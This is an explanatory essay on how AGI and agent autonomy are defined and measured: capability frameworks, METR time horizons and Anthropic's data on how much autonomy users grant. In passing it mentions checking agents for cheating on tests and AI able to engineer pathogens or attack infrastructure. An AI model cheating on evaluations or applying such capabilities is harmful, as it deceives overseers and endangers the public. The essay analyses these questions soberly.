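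Generality gets much less detail than performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality based on the range of tasks an agent masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the earlier framework for dividing systems only into narrow and general. Finer levels would help with current AI, because much of the debate is about systems that are plainly not narrow but still have surprising gaps.

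### A profile of faculties: Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Legg and Morris also worked with Burnell and others on Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which starts from mental faculties instead of jobs. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same private tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

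The comparison group is now a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This can greatly lower the standard for specialised knowledge. Most adults have never kept a company's books, so a system could beat the median adult at an accounting question and still be worse than any working bookkeeper.

Beating the human median on all ten faculties is, in one respect, a higher standard than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say a system that meets it is likely to do well in many real settings. About half the people sampled would beat the median on any single faculty, but far fewer would do so on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would (½ to the tenth power). Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is surely higher, but a system that passed would still have fewer weak spots than the typical person.

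Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. They admit that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event tests its ability to search rather than its memory. They would handle such cases test by test.

No one has yet used the framework to judge a real system. Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are largely missing.

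### An educated adult's abilities: Hendrycks and colleagues

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Ten broad abilities each carry 10% of the score, and 100% signifies AGI. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together.

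| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

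Each broad ability contains narrower ones, which come with descriptions and sample questions. To test long-term memory storage, a grader might tell the system about somebody on Monday and ask for the person's name on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid relying on a fixed dataset because automatic tests tend to cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure. Graders can instead use whatever tests are best at the time, which should help the definition last. But different graders may reach different scores, which makes the definition harder to use for settling a bet.

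The total depends heavily on how the parts are combined. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 come from handling images and sound, including remembering them. Someone who only wanted help with written work would have seen a smaller improvement. If a system were only as good as its weakest ability, there would have been no improvement, since both models score zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

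Whether a system passes can also depend on its tools. One of the sample tasks is to format a balance sheet to a new standard that the user and the system discussed earlier in the week. A system might manage this by rereading the week's conversation or searching a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. They argue that rereading everything is inefficient and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Under Google DeepMind's approach, a built-in notes file could count as part of the system, provided that the human participants had one too. An employer probably wouldn't mind a system relying on notes, as human bookkeepers do, as long as the notes worked.

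The "well-educated adult" is also a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, not just anyone with a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, which makes it hard to know what score a real educated adult would get.

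The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars but isn't generally intelligent. For the same reason, they don't treat their score as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score of 57% is mainly useful as an example of how the method works.

### Efficient learning: Chollet's definition

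All these scores measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this confuses intelligence with skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They would rank equally on performance, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

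Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that ordinary people find easy and that a system can't solve just by remembering similar ones. Typically, the test-taker sees a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version. Later systems have far exceeded that, and the designers have released a third, ARC-AGI-3.

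An evaluator who applied the definition to bookkeeping might invent a new set of accounting rules, give a person and an AI three worked examples each, and see who did better on the fourth. The hard part would be making the comparison fair, because the AI may have read every accounting textbook, while the person has decades of everyday experience and whatever abilities evolution supplied. There is no agreed way to measure these on one scale. ARC-AGI partly avoids the problem by using puzzles that need little knowledge, but the conclusion then depends on whether skill at those puzzles carries over to other tasks.

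The definition also lacks a threshold. Efficiency is a matter of degree, so someone who wants an AGI milestone has to add a cutoff, such as learning as efficiently as a typical adult. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable, because an AI system that learned slowly but had already mastered most office jobs would change the economy a great deal, though it might struggle when the jobs changed.

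### One claim under five definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against several families of definitions to see how much the choice of definition matters. The claim was that current AI systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote it himself to summarize arguments made between 2023 and 2025, and judged it on evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

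| What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | Can pass | Passes if the evaluator accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Paid work | Undecided | No evidence that AI was replacing labour broadly |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Falls short | The systems were Emerging, not Competent |
| An educated adult's profile | Fails | Serious weaknesses, especially in long-term memory |
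| Efficient learning | Fails | About a quarter of the new puzzles solved |

Aguilera Briones attributes the claim's appeal to the phrase "a well-educated adult". The phrase sounds like Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, but they require a system to match the adult across the whole profile of abilities, while the claim requires only "many" tasks, which the person making it can choose after seeing what the systems do well.

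A defender could reply that the stricter definitions set the bar in the wrong place. It may seem perverse to disqualify a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do over puzzles or the way it stores memories. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force and treats it as a claim about which definition should have authority. He wants people to make it openly and declare any interest they have in the answer.

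He also considers people who reject any single threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes a related position and collects widely varying definitions of AGI. One requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, a standard very few people would think a well-educated adult could meet.

The comparison is a preprint by one author, who selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone. He acknowledges this and calls for independent evaluators to repeat it. The result is also less surprising than it may look, because a claim about "many" tasks was bound to have trouble meeting definitions that require breadth. The family with the lowest scores is represented by an archetype he constructed, while the other four are represented by published examples. Newer results might change the verdict on efficient learning. His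 scores aren't needed to show that the same evidence can support "yes", "no" and "not enough information", so more evidence of ability won't necessarily end the argument.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that choosing a better definition would help. In "AGI is not a milestone", a 2025 essay on their blog AI Snake Oil, they argue that a declaration of AGI, under whatever definition, would give businesses, developers and policymakers no reason to act differently. (Companies that have written AGI into a contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, are an exception.)

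Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison with nuclear weapons gives people the wrong picture of AGI. Building the bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and the weapon immediately affected the war and the world order. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be as obvious or to have such immediate effects. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it AGI while others saw marginal improvements, a disagreement that would hardly be possible if AGI were as easy to recognize as an explosion.

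They argue that AGI wouldn't have immediate effects because useful technologies spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to write rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%; it was remarkable because it continued for decades. Workers also adapt by moving from tasks AI makes cheap to tasks it can't yet do, so the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter keeps changing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that generality isn't enough to transform society unless the technology also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

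Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads quickly, so they expect no country to keep a large lead for long. The benefits would go to the country that used AI most effectively, and reaching AGI a few months early would matter little.

Next they separate *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from *power*, the ability to change the environment. They say that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI". Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments require someone to give the AI access and permission. If power depends on human choices, there may be no level of capability at which people inevitably lose control. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, and they want regulation to strengthen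 those reasons.

Finally, they find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world and can't be tested in a laboratory. For instance, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if society refuses to let it run experiments on people. They also doubt that anyone can build a simulation as messy as a real job, so people would learn that AI had reached the milestone only after it had spread through the economy.

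Definitions based on a system's internals require it to understand the world or plan as people do. Researchers can't reliably observe whether it does, and AI may transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect. Definitions based on behaviour, usually benchmark scores, are much easier to check, but developers can build systems that do well on the benchmark without being useful elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an improved o3 that becomes superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. Whether that would meet the milestone depends on which tools the definition allows.

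### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A milestone arguably doesn't need to mark a sudden change. Google DeepMind's AGI levels don't depend on one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American. A roller coaster's height limit doesn't mark a sudden change either, but it is useful because the operator can measure a child and knows what to do with the result. A definition of AGI can be defended in the same way only if it comes with a usable measure and someone has a decision that depends on it.

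Morris and colleagues had already suggested an answer to the problem with impact-based definitions, which is to ask whether a system *could* replace workers, not whether it has. This weakens the example of the medical researcher. People who ban AI experiments withhold power from the system, but the ban isn't evidence of what the system is capable of. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this same distinction between power and capability elsewhere in the essay.

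Their doubt about simulating real jobs is harder to answer. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's trial of its own office work come closer to real jobs than the exam questions the essay criticises, but both still leave a lot out. Evaluators can test fairly well whether AI has the potential to do some jobs, but they can't yet do this for most economically valuable work.

The argument from slow diffusion is weakest where one organisation's use of AI is enough to matter. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals and accountants to reorganise, because it already has the models and skilled staff, and the work is largely digital. If the research sped up enough, much more capable models could arrive while most offices were still learning to use the old ones. Sarma and colleagues regard AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid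 gains in capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI already does a significant part of AI research and that bottlenecks remain. Computing power is limited and expensive, some abilities may require data from slow interaction with the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They concede that they could be wrong, and that self-improving AI might speed up progress without limit and cause some abrupt effects even if wider adoption stayed slow. They therefore support early-warning systems for self-improving AI, but they don't think definitions of AGI would provide the warning, because either AGI or self-improving AI could arrive well before the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish the two, using "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input.

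Some dangers could also come from a single user. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI. The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring here, because an attacker would want to give the system whatever access it needed.

These objections support using specific milestones more than they support keeping AGI as a milestone. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete multi-week software projects alone, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials could act on either milestone without agreeing on whether the system was AGI.

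## Measuring autonomy

A government planning for AI to complete multi-week software projects alone would have to decide what "alone" means. Researchers use "autonomy" both for what an agent can do without help and for what people let it do without approval. *Defining AI Agents* describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Evaluators can test what an agent can do without help, but they have to look at how people set up and use their agents to learn what those agents are allowed to do.

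### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what its user still has to do. In their running example, the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request |
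| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about sources and direction; the user can comment but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and involves the user only when the consequences are serious |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch or shut it down in an emergency |

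The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level, so a developer could turn a level 2 agent into a level 5 agent by removing its pauses, without making it any better at research. "The first level 5 agent" is therefore a poor capability milestone. A simple program that unsubscribes its owner from mailing lists without asking permission would qualify, and Feng and colleagues say that a not very capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

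The levels are more useful for stating the conditions of a milestone. An agent can finish half a day's programming more easily at level 2, where a person can help when it gets stuck, than at level 5. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to let a user work with the agent during a test, because most benchmarks only record how often an agent succeeds by itself.

Autonomy can be distinguished from *agency*, which is roughly an agent's capacity to act on its intentions. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. Giving an agent a web browser is therefore a different decision from letting it browse unsupervised.

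### Capability and permission on separate scales

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), proposes one scale for how much an agent could handle, which Feng and colleagues don't offer, and another for how much an organisation allows. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval before they start.

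| Capability level | What the agent can do | Highest permission level | What people do at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | A1, "hands on" | Carry out the task, calling the agent for parts of it |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice, then decide and act themselves |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise, approving actions or making sure they can be undone |
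| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand, and handle exceptions |
| C5 | Run an entire operation and adapt to changes | A5, "mind off" | Set policies |

An organisation first rates the agent's capability, which caps the permission it can receive. Then it lowers the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the organisation has to redesign the application. Two equally capable agents can end up at different levels because their risks differ. A programmer can undo the changes that a coding agent saves to a version-controlled project, but nobody can undo a bad command to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues say that one of their company's data engineering agents is rated high for capability but deliberately held to a lower permission level. They expect most applications to stay between A1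 and A3.

The cap on autonomy for less capable systems looks too strict, since a thermostat has very little capability and runs unattended for years. Zheng and colleagues seem to accept this, because they write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table doesn't include this exception.

Zheng and colleagues' capability levels are also very broad. They put advanced coding agents at C4, whether an agent can manage an hour's work or a month's. They chose broad levels because company rules that depended on particular benchmarks would go out of date. Forecasters need finer levels, since coding agents could improve enormously for years without leaving C4.

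### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, provides a continuous scale.

METR starts by timing people on the tasks. The original tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the people METR hires average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a programmer's review of the method on emptysqua.re, adds that these people could earn bonuses for speed or success and had an eight-hour limit.

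METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, counting only successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. Leaving out the failures can make a hard task look shorter than it is. If one person finishes in five hours and two others give up, the task still counts as five hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the time its own testers took.

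METR then puts a model in a harness, adjusts the harness using a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight attempts per task for the original measurements. A program scores each attempt, and METR's staff check for cheating before they accept the results.

The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1. It predicts the chance *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*:

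*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 5 to 10 minutes changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

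### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length.

The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 4 to 1 at 80% and 1 to 1 at 50%. The odds fall by a factor of four as task length grows from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, which is about 3.42 doublings. So *β* is ln 4 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41, which means each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

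| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Eight hours is 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the odds of success fall to about 0.74 to 1, or 43%. On this curve, the model fails almost three in ten one-hour tasks and completes more than four in ten eight-hour tasks, so a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that it can do every shorter task and no longer ones.

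The middle of the curve is uncertain too. METR's statement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted that the model was as good as the upper end suggests, but said it had too few long tasks to rule that out. A commenter pointed out that the model had completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The curve smooths over this unevenness, giving a 57% chance of success on a three-hour task, but its 43% for an eight-hour task is close to the model's results on the longer tasks.

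The 99% horizon is much shorter. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 means halving the 50% horizon 11.3 times, which gives about 7 seconds. This figure is extrapolated from a curve whose slope here comes from two points, at 27 minutes and almost five hours. Nobody measured a 99% success rate on seven-second tasks, so the figure is weak evidence against relying on the model for a task that takes a person ten seconds. A small change in the slope would also change the figure a lot. If the 80% horizon had been 54 minutes instead of 27, the same calculation would give about 1 minute.

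METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks had faulty marking, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

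This makes the 80% figure for Opus 4.5 fragile too, because 27 minutes falls inside the flat stretch. If 2-minute and 27-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slight change in the model's success rate could move its 80% horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. A milestone of "30 minutes with 80% reliability" would therefore be worded more precisely than it could be measured.

### The latest horizons and doubling times

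The horizon has grown from seconds to a working day or more in under four years. Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, who rounds them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
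| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer ones.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a correction in March 2026 later lowered some recent estimates. Four months is now the usual figure for the recent trend. The table gives a similar rate. The horizon rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out 35 months later, so it doubled about every 4.7 months.

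The faster trend surprised people who knew the data well. In January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also says she doesn't take that estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a milestone had been set at 40 hours, one working week, Opus 4.6 could already have passed it, or the milestone could still have been almost a year away, assuming a doubling time of four months.

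Changing the tasks can also move a model across a threshold. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. On METR's larger set, its horizon was 55% longer, at about three and a half hours, while Opus 4.5's was only 11% longer. GPT-5 would have reached a three-hour milestone only on the larger set, so a milestone's definition needs to include the version of the test.

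METR has since extended the tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks make it possible to distinguish strong models again, but timing people on them is as slow as Newman foresaw, so more of the human times are likely to be estimates.

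### Running time, context and mess

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent that takes 40 minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours has shown the same capability as one that takes all night, though the longer run might mean the agent had trouble with the task.

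A task's total length alone isn't enough to measure autonomy. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The human workers METR compares agents with come to a task without background, much like new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project might do a "two-hour" task in half an hour. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

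Most office work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents get in the way, few tasks require making good use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

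The second objection, that METR's workers were slower than typical professionals, matters less for the trend than for a milestone set at a fixed number of hours. If the workers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The milestone, however, might be declared one doubling time too early. The concern about messy work is more serious, since METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

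METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time-horizon measurements to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but the lengths of the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so anyone citing an "eight-hour horizon" needs to specify the kind of work.

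### A lower horizon on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some idea of the gap between tests and ordinary work by estimating how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

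METR's formula can convert these figures into a rough horizon. If the typical task in each group is at the geometric midpoint of the group's range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon was around 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. METR had measured a horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. By this estimate, the horizon is several times shorter on real research tasks than on METR's tests, but it doubles almost as fast, about every five months.

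In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the horizon for real work at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is widening. This can be true even if the 50% horizon is growing quickly. On the same rough calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. Both figures lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range, so they deserve little more trust than the seven seconds for Opus 4.5. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, in which case success rates on "four-hour tasks" would understate progress.

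Naam's comparison seems right about the level but less reliable about the trend. The level determines a milestone's date. AI models reached the milestone "half of all four-hour tasks" on METR's tests by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's agents had not quite reached it on the company's own work by October 2026.

### Work that is easy to check

Agents have done best on software that is very large but easy to check. Redwood Research described models that, given the right harness, did what looked like three to twelve months of useful software work. This is hard to place on METR's scale, because METR's measurements stopped being reliable at 16 hours. Three months is about 500 working hours, around 30 times that length, and a year is more than 100 times. If METR's trend applied to this kind of work, going from 16 hours to three to twelve months would take five to seven more doublings, or roughly two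 years.

This is partly because an agent can correct mistakes it can detect. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. If automatic tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs them, the same model ends up with each step right 99.9% of the time, and its chance of finishing without an error rises to 90%. This also explains why the harness matters so much to Redwood's result, since it has to run the tests, keep track of the failures and send the agent back to work.

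Such a project may not be one long task in METR's sense. Good tests can divide a year of work into thousands of small repairs, each of which the agent can attempt without remembering much about the others. Redwood's observation would then be weaker evidence of sustained judgment, though the work would be just as useful to somebody who needs the software. Redwood's figure of three to twelve months is also an estimate of how long the work would have taken people, and measuring that would require timing a team for a year.

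Agents do much worse on tasks that nobody can write a quick test for. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It links this to training, where developers can use automatic marking to reward a model for correct code or mathematics, but not for choosing a good research direction, because success there is hard to define and slow to appear.

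How easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain where agents succeed. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve its models, even though one might expect the code to be easier to test. Whether agents reached a milestone for "research tasks" would depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind it included.

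### How much autonomy people grant

A horizon measures what an agent can do when nobody stops it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines how far people let agents go. The company used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, along with sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. A *turn* in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

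The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell a little. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to a rush of new users and the end of the holidays, when people had been trying hobby projects.

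People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| Measure | Earlier or newer users | Later or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session, among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

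Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving each action, and they also interrupt it more often. A beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. On Feng and colleagues' scale, such a user is moving towards level 4 or 5, but she is still watching. Counting approvals alone would miss this oversight, as would a rule that required people to approve every action.

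Anthropic's staff intervened less while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of autonomy than longer turns, because it shows that people stepped in less without getting worse results. But Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic's staff probably know how to use Claude better than almost anyone.

The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary, so a developer could lengthen the turns by training the agent to ask less. That would increase granted autonomy without necessarily improving the work.

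Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of the actions that customers' agents took outside Claude Code, and judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved less often in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%), probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

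### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it has in practice. It notes that Opus 4.5 had a METR horizon of nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic rightly warns against comparing the two figures directly. The five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that works several times faster than a person might finish a five-hour task in well under an hour, so the longest turns may already be close to the model's measured limit. METR's tests also involve no real consequences and nobody who might interrupt the agent.

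Reliability also makes the comparison harder. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on five-hour tasks. On the curve for Opus 4.5, a 90% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 7 minutes. Short turns may therefore reflect a sensible view of the model's reliability as much as a lack of trust. The median of 45 seconds is even weaker evidence about trust, because many requests are small.

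The growth of the longest turns is better evidence for an overhang. They lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each model release if ability were the only limit. Users also granted more autonomy as they gained experience, which suggests that beginners allowed the agent less autonomy than it could handle. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, or may have learned which jobs suit the agent. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some beginners may not yet have found the setting that changes this.

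A fairer test would give some users an agent that stops less often and compare their finished work, including the time spent fixing it, with that of similarly experienced users whose agent stops more often. If the results were as good, the difference in autonomy would be overhang, meaning that the agent could already handle more autonomy than users had given it. If the results were worse, users would have been right to stop the agent more often.

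## Deciding where to draw the line

People who agree on what to measure still have to decide how much of it is enough. An AI company that wants to know when AI can do its programming could set a fixed score, such as a certain time horizon for an agent to reach. It could compare the agent with its own programmers on the same jobs. Or it could estimate how much less software it would produce if every programmer left, which is a *human-removal test*. AI might reach these thresholds years apart.

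### Fixed scores

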